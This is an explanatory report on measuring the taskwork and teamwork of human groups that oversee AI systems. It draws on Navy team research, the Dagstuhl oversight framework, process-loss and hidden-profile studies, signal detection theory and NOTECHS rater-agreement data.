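# Measuring teamwork and taskwork separately in groups that oversee AI systems

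## Teamwork, taskwork and what it means to oversee an AI system together

Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines and with one another, divides what team members do into taskwork and teamwork. Taskwork is the work on the task itself, including work with its tools, machines and systems. Teamwork is what members do with one another to get the task done, such as sharing information, backing each other up and settling disagreements. In an operating theatre, for example, the technical skill of the surgeon, the nurse and the anaesthetist is taskwork, and the communication between them is teamwork (McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues, 2017, *The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance*).

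The same division applies to people who oversee AI systems. An oversight group is two or more people who share responsibility for monitoring, reviewing or testing an AI system. An evaluator can score the group on its outcomes, such as the share of AI errors it caught, or on how it worked, which includes both its checking (taskwork) and its cooperation (teamwork).

### Origins in Navy training

The paired terms "teamwork" and "taskwork" come from a US Navy research programme. From April 1985, psychologists at Old Dominion University in Norfolk, Virginia, worked with the Naval Training Systems Center to find out how a ship's team changes as it trains. Morgan, Glickman and three colleagues published the first technical report, *Measurement of Team Behaviors in a Navy Environment*, in 1986. Glickman and Zimmer (1989) summarised the later work in *Team Evolution and Maturation*. In their model,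 a team develops along separate taskwork and teamwork tracks, which converge once the team is mature. Glickman and Zimmer complained that Navy training had concentrated on taskwork and largely neglected teamwork.

The programme studied 13 teams at a naval gunfire school, 11 at an anti-submarine warfare school and 31 at a guided missiles school. A ship had to pass the gunfire course before holding live-fire exercises. Data from that school yielded a taskwork factor and a teamwork factor (with a third, for jelling) that were distinct early in the course and converged towards its end. At the missile school, each team came for a single session of about four and a half hours, so the researchers could measure it only once. They gave the instructors a two-item form that produced separate scores for teamwork and taskwork. The teamwork item covered whether members understood how their positions related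 to each other and got information to the proper people. The taskwork item covered whether members knew their tasks and carried them out effectively and efficiently.

Thirteen teams is a small sample for establishing a factor structure. *An Analysis Of Team Evolution And Maturation* (1993), a later test of the same model, found that task and team activities were distinguishable in the middle phases of training but not at the beginning or end. The two studies differ on beginners, but both found that the distinction fades by the end of training, which makes it harder to justify giving an experienced group two separate scores.

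### What the definitions leave open

Bowers, Braun and Morgan (1997) defined taskwork as "interactions with tasks, tools, machines, and systems". Salas, Sims and Burke adopted that wording in *Is There a “Big Five” in Teamwork?* (2005). Marks, Mathieu and Zaccaro (2001) described taskwork as what a team is doing and teamwork as "how they are doing it with each other".

Researchers define taskwork differently. According to Paris, Salas and Cannon-Bowers, in *Teamwork in multi-person systems* (2000), taskwork consists of the behaviours that belong to each member's own position. Arthur, Edwards and colleagues, in *Team Task Analysis* (2005), count as taskwork everything the team does to understand and perform its job, including jobs that no member can do alone. In the simulated tank battle they studied, one person can aim the gun, but timing the tank's movement to the gunner's shots takes two.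 That timing is teamwork under the first definition and taskwork under the second.

Researchers also disagree about what teamwork includes. Salas and colleagues include thoughts and feelings as well as actions. McEwan and colleagues note that researchers have published 29 frameworks of teamwork, and find general agreement only that it comprises observable and measurable behaviours. An evaluator who has a rater observe the team with a checklist is therefore using the narrower definition, and might miss distrust that two overseers keep to themselves.

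### Teams, and what counts as doing well

A team, for Salas and colleagues, is two or more people with specified roles who interact adaptively, interdependently and dynamically towards a common and valued goal. Most of the weight falls on interdependence, which Arthur and colleagues treat as the feature that separates a team from a mere group. They grade it on a five-step scale:

1. The work is not a team task at all, and one person does it alone.
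2. In pooled work, members do their parts separately and nothing flows between them.
3. In sequential work, the job passes from one member to the next, mostly in one direction.
4. In reciprocal work, it goes back and forth between members over a period of time.
5. In intensive work, members must diagnose a problem and solve it together.

To test their scales, Arthur and colleagues trained 52 male students in four-person teams on a simulated tank battle over two weeks. The students' ratings agreed closely and distinguished tasks designed for individuals from those designed for teams. A single rating of the whole job's workflow was also more strongly related to team performance than an average of task-by-task ratings. A hospital safety board does very different work, but the method takes little enough effort to try there.

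Salas and colleagues also distinguish team performance from team effectiveness. Team performance is the result of the team's actions, regardless of how the team achieved it. Team effectiveness includes both the result and how members interacted to reach it. They want to measure both because factors outside a team can make it succeed or fail, so the result alone may give a poor picture of the team.

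### Human oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a fairly full account of human oversight that came from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned people to the role and trained them for it, so noticing an error by chance does not count as oversight.

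The work runs in a loop. Overseers monitor the system, assess the risk against the goals of oversight, decide what to do (which may be nothing) and intervene. The intervention changes the situation, and they go back to monitoring. Gaube and colleagues place this loop in at least three layers of an organisation:

- In the real-time layer, people correct or stop single outputs before they do harm.
- In the systemic layer, people look across many cases for faults such as drift, a decline in the system's accuracy over time, and may retrain or redesign the system.
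- In the compliance layer, people enforce regulations and contracts, for instance by ordering a retraining.

Two years earlier, many researchers still described a lone overseer. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define oversight as supervision by at least one natural person, typically with authority to influence the system. On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if that person has enough causal power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. All four are properties of an individual. Two overseers could each have all of them and still let an error through because each left the case to the other. Gaube and colleagues encountered this risk when they worked through a hiring example with two designated overseers. Their framework accounts for it by including coordination between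 people with divided responsibilities in the capability to intervene, alongside authority, expertise, willingness and awareness of the situation.

Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Salas and colleagues would call that result performance rather than effectiveness. A hospital evaluating "effective oversight" could therefore end up measuring something quite different from one evaluating "an effective team".

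### Sorting the work in a radiology department

The main worked example in the Dagstuhl framework is a radiology department where an AI tool reads head CT scans, flags suspected bleeding and drafts the report. Most of the actions Gaube and colleagues describe can easily be classified as taskwork or teamwork, although they do not use those terms.

| Action | Layer | Kind of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
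| A radiologist spots a false negative: the tool has missed a bleed that is there | Real-time | Taskwork |
| The radiologist judges that the miss endangers the patient and changes the report | Real-time | Taskwork |
| The radiologist passes a pattern of such misses to the clinical safety officer | Real-time to systemic | Teamwork |
| The safety officer reviews the pattern and weighs its clinical impact | Systemic | Taskwork |
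| A governance committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients | Systemic | Taskwork in the substance, teamwork in reaching agreement |
| The clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and informs the digital health team | Systemic | Taskwork, then teamwork |

The distinction is most useful in the third row. A radiologist can catch every bleed the tool misses on her own list and tell nobody. Her taskwork is excellent, and her patients are safe. But the safety officer, who could have had the tool restricted, never learns that there is a pattern, and a colleague on the night shift may not catch the same kind of miss.

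Other actions are harder to classify. A radiologist who disagrees with the tool may ask a colleague for a second opinion, which Gaube and colleagues list as an intervention but which is also an interaction between members. Monitoring is even harder. Salas and colleagues name mutual performance monitoring, which means checking a teammate's work for mistakes, as one of the five core components of teamwork. (The others are team leadership, backup behaviour, adaptability and team orientation.) Members of an oversight group also monitor a machine, which is taskwork by the 1997 definition unless the machine counts as a teammate. And when a senior radiologist audits the decisions of junior ones, watching colleagues is the assigned task. The same act can be teamwork or taskwork depending on whose job it is, so a rating form with a single line for "monitoring" will mix the two.

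### Crews, committees and red teams

Oversight groups differ considerably in how much teamwork their job needs. Researchers have proposed many typologies of teams. Sundstrom's, from 1999, has six types: management, service, production, project, action and parallel. Salas and colleagues find that such labels have caused confusion and recommend looking at the tasks a team performs.

A control-room crew watches a live system and has little time to act. Gaube and colleagues give the example of air traffic control, where AI tools predict the paths of aircraft, warn of conflicts and recommend ways to resolve them. Each controller watches one sector of airspace, and every decision to accept or override a recommendation is an act of oversight. Supervisors monitor the workload across sectors, which they can split or merge. Judging whether an alert is false is taskwork, while teamwork includes handing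 an aircraft over safely at the edge of a sector and warning the supervisor that false alerts are piling up. The work is reciprocal most of the time and intensive when something goes wrong. According to Gaube and colleagues, this kind of oversight may fail because controllers have too much to do, or because they and their supervisor are unclear about who is responsible for what. A test of each controller's skill would be unlikely to detect the confusion over responsibility.

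A review committee works from accumulated evidence and never sees the live case. In the radiology example, senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers review clusters of overrides, incident reports and shifts in how often the tool raises an alert. They do this every week or month, and again after an incident. Their taskwork is to tell random variation from real drift, while their teamwork consists mostly of discussion. For example, the designer may know about a software update that the clinicians have not heard of, and somebody has to mention it before the committee votes on suspending the tool.

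Red teams fit the definition of oversight less well. A red team is a group of people who attack a system to find its faults, often before anyone has deployed it. The developers usually make the repairs, so the last step of the Dagstuhl loop happens outside the group. The members of a red team may also hardly work together. If ten people attack a chatbot separately and an organiser adds up what they found, the work is pooled and there is almost no teamwork to score. The work becomes reciprocal when, for example, one member posts a half-working attack and another finishes it, and the group's habits of sharing then start to matter. Arthur and colleagues warn that team-building is misplaced where interdependence is very low. A teamwork score is misplaced there too, so it seems sensible to find out how the work flows before rating the cooperation.

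### Why not just count the errors caught?

Paris and colleagues recommend measuring both process and outcome, because flawed processes occasionally lead to successful outcomes. A crew can be lucky or have an easy week. Outcomes still matter because overseers are there to prevent harm, and under the Dagstuhl definition their work is effective if it does so. A patient with a bleed in the brain needs somebody to find it, however well the department communicates.

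The Navy's results can be used to argue for or against measuring a team's behaviour as well as its outcomes. All 13 gunfire teams passed their final examination, so pass or fail results could not distinguish them. Glickman and Zimmer then used the examination scores to divide the teams into more and less effective ones, and reported that their behavioural measures showed the same division. If that is all such measures do, an evaluator who already has the scores has little reason to use them. The same objection applies to a group overseeing an AI system if the evaluator already knows whether it caught the errors.

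## What an outcome score can and cannot reveal: formal models

A second score is worth having if two groups can catch the same share of errors for different reasons, and if those reasons call for different remedies. The psychologist Ivan Steiner supplied the basic idea in 1972. Someone who knows a group's resources and the demands of its task can estimate the most the group could produce, which Steiner called its potential productivity. Groups usually fall short of it, and the shortfall is process loss. *The case of process loss in a variety of tasks* gives Steiner's view as an equation:

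Actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

Hackman and Morris added a term for process gains in 1975, because members sometimes do better together than their separate efforts would predict. An outcome score measures only the left-hand side of the equation. A group with high potential that wastes a third of it can get the same score as a weaker group that wastes none of its potential.

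### Estimating what a group could have done

To use the equation, an evaluator needs an estimate of the group's potential. *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) describes measuring how the same people, or similar ones, perform alone and then combining their results into a hypothetical group product. Psychologists call this benchmark a nominal group. In brainstorming experiments, for instance, people write down ideas in separate rooms, and the experimenter merges the lists, counting duplicates once. Groups that brainstorm together hardly ever match that total, mainly because only one person can talk at a time.

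How to combine the individual results depends on the task. Steiner distinguished several types, and three of them are useful for oversight:

- In an additive task, the group's result is the sum of what the members produce. A red team that counts the distinct faults its members find is doing an additive task.
- In a disjunctive task, the group has to settle on one answer, so its potential is that of its best member. Catching an error in a single AI output is disjunctive if one person's objection is enough to stop it.
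- In a conjunctive task, every member has to succeed, so the potential is that of the weakest member. Suspending an AI tool becomes conjunctive if every member of a committee must be convinced separately.

Suppose each member has a 50% chance of spotting a given error, independently of the others. On a disjunctive task, where only one member needs to spot it, two members have a 75% chance and three have 87.5%, while a twenty-first member adds less than a millionth to the probability. If all of them must spot it, the chance falls to 25% with two members and 12.5% with three. Whether a larger group has more or less potential therefore depends on the rule for acting.

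The group also has to accept its best member's answer. Some answers are obviously right once somebody proposes them, which psychologists call a eureka effect. For example, anyone can check whether a citation in an AI-written report is made up. A small bias in a risk score is less obvious, so the person who spots it may not convince the others. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 study by Torrance, who gave a problem to three-person US Air Force crews, each with a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. One crew in ten failed to adopt the right answer when the pilot had found it before the discussion, compared with one in three when the gunner, who had the lowest status, had found it. A count of wrong answers would not distinguish crews that failed to adopt a right answer from crews in which nobody had found one.

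### Facts that only one member holds

Torrance's crews each had a member who knew the answer. A group can also have all the information it needs even though every member, judging alone, would get the answer wrong. Researchers call this a hidden profile.

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives an example in which three people must choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, and all are equally convincing. Everyone knows the four facts for B and one of the facts for A. The other six facts for A are split among them, two to each person. Each person therefore knows three facts for A and four for B, and prefers B. If they told one another everything, they would all know seven facts for A and four for B, and would prefer A.

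In their experiment, students at Miami University met in groups of four to choose a student body president from three hypothetical candidates, each with a profile of 16 items. The best candidate had eight positive items, four neutral and four negative, while each rival had four positive, eight neutral and four negative. In one condition, every student read the full profiles. In another, each student read only two of the best candidate's eight positive items, all four negative ones, and a flattering selection of items about one of the rivals. Although the members of each group together still had the complete profiles, groups with split information tended to choose whichever candidate most members had preferred beforehand. The students' recall before and after the discussion suggested that talking had preserved their distorted views of the candidates.

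Stasser and Titus explain this with a model of biased sampling. Members mention only some of what they know and favour facts that support the option they already prefer. A fact that everyone knows is also more likely to come up because more people can mention it. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all four members comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact known to only one.

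Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, studied which parts of a discussion affect a group's decision. Their three-person groups had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Every member received the same half of the information, and the researchers divided the rest evenly among them. The groups spent more of their discussion on the shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of the decision. Rating an oversight group on how freely its members share information can therefore mislead, because they may talk a lot but mostly tell each other what they already know.

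### Splitting a detection score

The following decomposition is this report's own construction, and it is arithmetic rather than an established test. It applies Steiner's idea to seeded faults, which are errors that an evaluator plants in an AI system's output so that there is a known answer to score against. Members first examine the output separately and note privately what looks wrong. They then talk, and decide as a group what to act on. The share of faults the group acts on is:

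Detection = coverage × conversion + (1 − coverage) × discovery

- Coverage is the share of faults that at least one member noticed privately.
- Conversion is the share of those noticed faults that the group acted on.
- Discovery is the share of the unnoticed faults that the group found, and acted on, through discussion.

Here are three groups that each face 20 seeded faults.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
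| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faults noticed by at least one member | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Noticed faults acted on | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Further faults found in discussion | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Coverage | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Conversion | 100% | 67% | 75% |
| Discovery | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Detection | 60% | 60% | 60% |

All three groups score 60%. Group A acts on everything its members notice, but they miss eight faults, so it needs better training, better tools or another member. Group B's members notice nearly every fault, but the group fails to act on six of them. Training that raised Group B's coverage to 100% would raise its score only to 67% if conversion stayed the same, while raising its conversion to 100% would bring the score to 90%. Group C drops three faults that a member had noticed and finds three that nobody had, so comparing its score with its members' notes would suggest that the discussion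 made no difference.

In Steiner's terms, coverage is the group's potential, and process loss is coverage × (1 − conversion), which is 30 points for Group B. The discovery term is the process gain that Hackman and Morris added to his equation.

Coverage is only roughly a measure of taskwork, and conversion only roughly a measure of teamwork. Coverage depends partly on how members divide the work. Two people who each notice 60% of the faults will cover 60% between them if they notice the same ones, and 84% if their misses are independent. Agreeing beforehand who checks what is a form of teamwork that raises coverage. Conversion can also fail for reasons that have little to do with cooperation. In the Dagstuhl framework, Gaube and colleagues separate the preconditions for monitoring (the information must be available, and overseers must detect it and interpret it correctly) from those for intervening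 (overseers must be able to act, and the action must be feasible). If Group B has no authority to stop the system, communication training won't improve its conversion.

Hidden profiles cause a different problem. Suppose one overseer knows that an AI tool's alerts have become rarer and another knows that the patients have become sicker. Neither fact is alarming alone, so neither overseer notes a fault. The evaluator then records a failure of coverage, although the group had enough information and failed to pool it. Discovery would be low, but so would it be for a fault that no discussion could have revealed. Members could note anything odd, even if they wouldn't call it an error. The evaluator could then check whether the combined notes would have been enough to reveal the fault.

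The private notes also let an evaluator break conversion down by whether one member or several noticed a fault, or by whether a junior or senior member noticed it. If Group B dropped six faults and a junior analyst was the only person who had noticed five of them, the group has roughly the problem that Torrance found in the aircrews.

### How much of the score is chance

A score on 20 faults gives only a rough estimate of a group's detection rate. If the true rate is p and the outcomes on different faults are independent, the standard error of the score on n faults is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.6 and n = 20 this is 0.11, so the 95% margin is about 21 points either way. A group that scores 60% could plausibly have a true rate of 40% or 80%. The evaluator would need about 92 faults to reduce the margin to 10 points.

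The decomposition does not solve this problem and in places makes it worse. Group B's conversion rate is based on the 18 faults its members noticed, so its margin of error is about 22 points. Its discovery rate is based on only the other two faults, so it is nearly useless. Groups A and B differ in coverage by 30 points, give or take 25, so a single test with 20 faults is barely enough to tell them apart. An evaluator who wants to break conversion down further, by rank or by the number of people who noticed each fault, needs many more faults or repeated tests.

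Real failures are usually rarer than seeded ones, so scores based on them are even noisier. For example, an AI tool might make one dangerous error per thousand scans in a department that reads 2,000 scans a month. In a month with exactly two such errors, a group that catches 60% of them in the long run has a 36% chance of scoring 100%, a 48% chance of scoring 50% and a 16% chance of scoring 0%. At this rate the department would need almost four years to accumulate 92 errors, and the vendor will probably have updated the tool by then. Errors that nobody catches may also never come to light, and without the total number of errors the evaluator can't calculate the catch rate.

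This is a practical argument for process measures, since a rater can watch a group work on a day when nothing goes wrong. It holds only if good process predicts whether a group catches errors.

### Adding false alarms

So far a group could get a perfect score by rejecting everything the AI system produces. Signal detection theory deals with this by scoring false alarms as well as hits. It treats each judgement as a decision on noisy evidence, and it separates how well people can tell faulty output from sound output (their sensitivity, d′) from how much evidence they want before they object (their criterion, c):

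d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs that people flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that they flag. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means people are guessing. A high c means they flag outputs only on strong evidence. The next table applies the formulas to three more groups that each review 20 faulty and 180 sound outputs.

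| | Faulty outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group D | 12 of 20 | 9 of 180 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Group E | 12 of 20 | 54 of 180 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Group F | 16 of 20 | 26 of 180 | 1.90 | 0.11 |

Groups D and E both catch 60% of the faults, but Group E is much worse at telling good output from bad. Group F is no better than Group D at this, but it catches 80% because it objects more readily. Whether that is an improvement depends on how disruptive a false alarm is. It might take a minute of a radiologist's time or ground an aircraft.

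Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to study oversight. They argue that effective oversight requires people to detect errors reliably, with "errors" meaning both inaccurate and unfair outputs. Features of the task, the system and the person may affect sensitivity, response bias or both. The distinction matters because overseers who can't recognise an error need different help from those who recognise it but are reluctant to report it.

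An experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows what an outcome score can miss even when people work alone. In it, 290 people judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no AI assistance. Others received a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, either by itself, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. The rest could explore the evidence with AI support but got no recommendation.

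Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the conditions, but the criterion did. Compared with people who had no assistance, the criterion was 0.19 lower for those who received a plain recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also received an explanation, so both groups needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the unassisted group, although they took much longer than people with a plain recommendation (48.5 seconds per decision against 28.9). Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion.

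The "signal" in this experiment was a theme in a word puzzle, so a lower criterion meant accepting a match too easily. For an overseer whose signal is an AI error, a lower criterion would mean objecting more. The participants were members of the public, and each made 20 judgements. Even so, scores based only on accuracy would have been about the same in all five conditions.

### The ideal group

Signal detection theory also gives a benchmark for groups. Sorkin, Hays and West (2001) compared real groups with an ideal one that combines its members' evidence perfectly. If the members' errors are independent, the ideal group's sensitivity is the root of the sum of squares:

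d′(ideal) = √(d′₁² + d′₂² + … + d′ₙ²)

The formula follows from weighting each member's evidence by that member's d′. Suppose the evidence each member perceives has a standard deviation of 1 and is higher by d′ᵢ, on average, when the output is faulty. In the weighted sum, the average difference between faulty and sound outputs is the sum of the squared d′ values, and the standard deviation of the noise is the square root of that sum. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives the formula.

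Four members with a d′ of 1 each could therefore reach 2 as a group. If they manage only 1.5, they have achieved three quarters of their potential, and the missing quarter is process loss, measured in a way that accounts for false alarms. Giving everyone's opinion equal weight can reduce a group's performance. A member with a d′ of 2 and a member with a d′ of 0.2 could ideally reach 2.01 together, but with equal weights they reach only 1.56, less than the stronger member would reach alone. In *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, a final report on team decision research for the US Air Force, Sorkin (2002) found that people do adjust the weight they give a source according to its expertise, its bias and its correlation with other sources, but not always optimally.

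Many groups vote instead of weighing evidence, and the voting rule greatly affects their results. If five members each have a d′ of 1 and an unbiased criterion, each flags 69% of faulty outputs and 31% of sound ones. If they vote independently, the results are as follows.

| The group acts if | Faulty outputs acted on | Sound outputs acted on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one member objects | 99.7% | 84% |
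| At least three object | 83% | 17% |
| All five object | 16% | 0.3% |

Sorkin, West and Robinson tested voting rules on real groups in *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule* (1998). Each member saw a noisy display and voted on whether it contained a signal. Groups of five and seven did best under a simple majority and worse under stricter rules, as the theory predicted. A simple majority is not always right for oversight, however, because missing a bleed in the brain does more harm than an unnecessary second look. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* argues generally for setting the number of votes required according to the two kinds of error, misses and false alarms.

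The voting table also shows a weakness in the coverage and conversion scores. At least one of the five members flags nearly every fault, so coverage is 99.7%, but conversion under majority voting is only 83%. To act on every warning, the group would also have to reject 84% of the sound outputs, so the lower conversion score doesn't by itself show that the group is ignoring its members' warnings. Filtering out bad objections involves some process loss, particularly when there is no eureka effect to show which objections are good. An evaluator should therefore calculate a conversion rate for false alarms as well. Group B may be doing its job well if it drops a third of its members' correct warnings and nearly all of their mistaken ones.

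### When the assumptions fail

The ideal-group formula assumes that members' errors are independent. People who oversee the same AI system usually see the same output, and often the same persuasive explanation for it, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Reviewers of the quorum paper commented that dependent errors are probably the rule rather than the exception, in nature and in the laboratory. If four members each have a d′ of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best they can do together is 1.26, compared with 2 if their errors were independent, and no number of extra members would take them past 1.41. An evaluator who assumed independence would conclude that a group scoring 1.26 was wasting over a third of its potential and blame its teamwork, even though the members were cooperating perfectly and the shortfall came from their correlated errors.

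A nominal group avoids part of this problem if the evaluator builds it from the faults real people found in the same outputs, because faults they all missed also lower the benchmark. Calculating the benchmark from average hit rates requires assuming independence again.

All of these scores also need a known right answer. Seeded faults provide one, though a group that is good at finding planted errors may be less good at finding errors that nobody thought to plant. Stasser and Titus had no such answer. They used "best" candidate to mean the one that most of the available information favoured, and they say explicitly that they did not mean the correct one.

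Fairness is harder still, so Langer and colleagues say that anyone applying signal detection theory to it must first choose a standard. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses one of their examples, in which a hiring system selects 30% of female candidates and 40% of male ones for interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The system's provider may have set a standard under which this counts as unfair, but Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the employer's overseers are bound by it. If they are, an overseer who lets the result stand has missed an error. If the employer reasonably uses a different standard, an overseer who objects has raised a false alarm. The same decision would therefore raise or lower the overseer's d′ depending on which standard applies.

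Finally, writing private notes may well change how people behave, though the decomposition assumes it does not. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe social loafing, in which people make less effort because nobody can identify their contribution. Private notes make each contribution identifiable, so members may check more carefully than usual, which would make coverage look too high. Someone who has written down a concern may also feel obliged to raise it, which would inflate conversion. An evaluator can test for both effects by having randomly chosen groups work without notes and comparing their detection scores with those of the other groups.

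Loafing also affects the benchmark. If members make less effort because they expect a colleague to catch what they miss, their notes will show low coverage, and the group will seem to need training. Only a comparison with people who believe they are checking alone would show that the members could do better and that being in a group holds them back.

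## How human factors measures each: ratings, staged events and knowledge tests

Private notes can show that a group dropped a correct warning. To learn how that happened, an evaluator has to watch the group at work or question its members. Human factors researchers have developed instruments for both since the 1980s, mainly for military crews, airline pilots and hospital teams.

Paris and colleagues reproduce a scheme by Cannon-Bowers and Salas (1997) that sorts the possible measures into four cells.

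| | Individual | Team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process | Cognitive processes, taskwork skills specific to a position | Information exchange, communication, supporting behaviour, team leadership |
| Outcome | Accuracy, latency (how long a response takes) | Mission effectiveness, combined latency and accuracy |

The share of AI errors that a group catches belongs in the bottom row. The top row provides separate scores for the group's taskwork and teamwork. The scheme has no cell for taskwork that needs two people, such as timing a tank's movement to the gunner's shots, so an evaluator has to decide where to put it.

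### Behavioural markers

A behavioural marker is an observable action that a trained rater scores as a sign of good or poor teamwork. Some of the best-known markers come from the US Navy. According to Roberts, Webster and colleagues (2022), in *State of science*, the Navy began a research programme on decision-making under stress after the USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 people. Ten years later, Smith-Jentsch and colleagues published a teamwork measure for crews who defend ships against air attack. It has four dimensions:

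- Information exchange is about whether members pass on what others need to know, preferably before anyone asks.
- Communication is about how they say it, for example whether their reports are clear and complete.
- Supporting behaviour includes correcting a colleague's mistake and helping someone who has too much to do.
- Initiative and leadership include giving guidance and setting priorities.

An overseer who mentions a software update so vaguely that nobody sees why it matters would score well on the first dimension and poorly on the second. All four dimensions describe teamwork, so an evaluator who uses them needs another instrument to measure taskwork.

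Raters can score markers on behaviourally anchored scales by comparing what they see with short descriptions of excellent, acceptable and poor performance. They can also use behavioural observation scales to rate how often the team did something. Roberts and colleagues point out that anchors can make raters look only for the behaviours on the list, and that frequency ratings depend on memory, so the beginning and end of a session may count for too much.

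### NOTECHS

NOTECHS ("non-technical skills"), the European system for rating airline pilots, covers more than teamwork. Four research institutes developed it in the late 1990s, when European aviation authorities wanted one method that large and small airlines could use in several countries. *Development of the NOTECHS (non-technical skills) system for assessing pilots’ CRM skills* (Flin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) describes the system. (CRM is crew resource management, the airlines' name for training in these skills.) An instructor or examiner watches a pilot in a simulator or on a flight and rates four categories, divided into 15 elements, on a five-point scale from "very poor" to "very good". The examiner also gives an overall verdict of acceptable or not acceptable.

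The last column of this table sorts the categories by the definitions of taskwork and teamwork, which Flin and colleagues do not do.

| Category | Example of good practice | Example of poor practice | Kind of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperation | Helps other crew members in demanding situations | Competes with others | Teamwork |
| Leadership and managerial skills | States the plan clearly and has it confirmed | Changes the plan without telling the crew | Mostly teamwork |
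| Situation awareness | Monitors and reports changes in the aircraft's systems | Does not ask for updates | Taskwork, which raters infer largely from talk |
| Decision-making | States alternative options | Does not check the outcome against the goal | Taskwork and teamwork |

"Non-technical" skills therefore include taskwork as well as teamwork. Keeping track of the aircraft's systems is taskwork under the 1997 definition because it involves interacting with a machine. Flin and colleagues call the first two categories social skills and the other two cognitive skills. Raters can't see cognition, so they infer it from what pilots say and do. A pilot who notices a failing system but keeps quiet may get a low rating for awareness, when the fault was not telling anyone.

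Averaging all four NOTECHS categories would mix teamwork with taskwork. To adapt NOTECHS for people who oversee an AI system, an evaluator could base the teamwork score on the first two categories and count monitoring and diagnosis towards the taskwork score. The evaluator would also need to score the group as a whole, because NOTECHS rates individual pilots.

Many airlines still use NOTECHS, according to the September 2025 edition of the UK Civil Aviation Authority's (CAA's) *Standards Document No. 29*. The CAA's guidance, *GM6 ORO.FC.115 Crew resource management (CRM) training*, lets each airline choose its rating scale, so a "good" at one airline may not equal a "good" at another.

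### How closely raters agree

A rating is of little use if it depends mainly on who gave it. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different raters give the same performance the same score. *Developing a method for evaluating CRM skills* (O'Connor, Hörmann and colleagues, 2002) describes a test of NOTECHS by 105 instructors from 14 European airlines. After about three hours of training, the instructors watched eight videos, averaging seven minutes, of pilots acting out situations in a Boeing 757 simulator, and rated both the captain and the first officer. In one video, the captain continued to London after an engine fire, against the first officer's good advice.

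O'Connor and colleagues measured agreement with an index called r_wg, which compares the spread of the actual ratings with the spread of random ones:

r_wg = 1 − (variance of the ratings ÷ variance of random ratings)

The agreement index r_wg is 1 if all raters agree and 0 if their ratings are as scattered as random choices. On a five-point scale, random ratings have a variance of 2. The variance of the instructors' ratings of the four categories was about 76% smaller, which gives an r_wg of 0.76 and a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

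That is good agreement for such short training, but it isn't enough to compare two people using one rating each. If two different instructors rate two equally good pilots, the difference between their ratings has a standard deviation of about one point (0.7 × √2). Averaging four independent raters for each pilot would halve it. So if an oversight group scores 3 for teamwork in spring and 4 in autumn, the change may be due only to having a different rater.

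The pass or fail verdicts were less consistent. Agreement was very high for most videos and very low for a few. In one difficult case, a captain persuaded the first officer to land with an illegally strong tailwind. The experts failed the captain and passed the first officer, but 46% of the instructors failed the first officer too. An almost even split gives an r_wg close to zero. The raters had to judge how assertive a first officer can be without making matters worse. A rater watching a junior analyst disagree with a department head would have the same difficulty.

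The experts also disagreed. O'Connor and colleagues had two groups of training captains, one from British Airways and one from Lufthansa, each agree on reference ratings. The groups gave different category ratings in 46% of cases, although only 6% of their ratings fell on opposite sides of the line between acceptable and poor. They gave the same pass or fail verdict in 13 of 16 cases. Differences in the airlines' standard procedures caused part of the disagreement. Hospitals that oversee the same AI tool under different procedures could have similar trouble agreeing on what good teamwork is.

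In three cases, the experts judged that a pilot had shown no decision-making to rate, so the correct response was "not observed", but only 14% to 22% of the instructors chose it. The others may have based their ratings on their general impression of the pilot. This would be a halo effect, in which one impression, such as a good result, influences ratings of everything else, though O'Connor and colleagues did not test this explanation. If raters do this, a teamwork score for a session that required little teamwork would partly reflect taskwork.

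More training should help raters agree. Flin and colleagues recommend at least two full days for raters, and the CAA calls robust instructor training essential for inter-rater reliability. Ratings also depend on the observation tool. Roberts and colleagues describe a 2018 review by Weingart and colleagues of nine tools for observing hospital teams on morning rounds. A single observer rated the same teams differently depending on the tool, and the tools did not consistently identify the same teams as good or bad.

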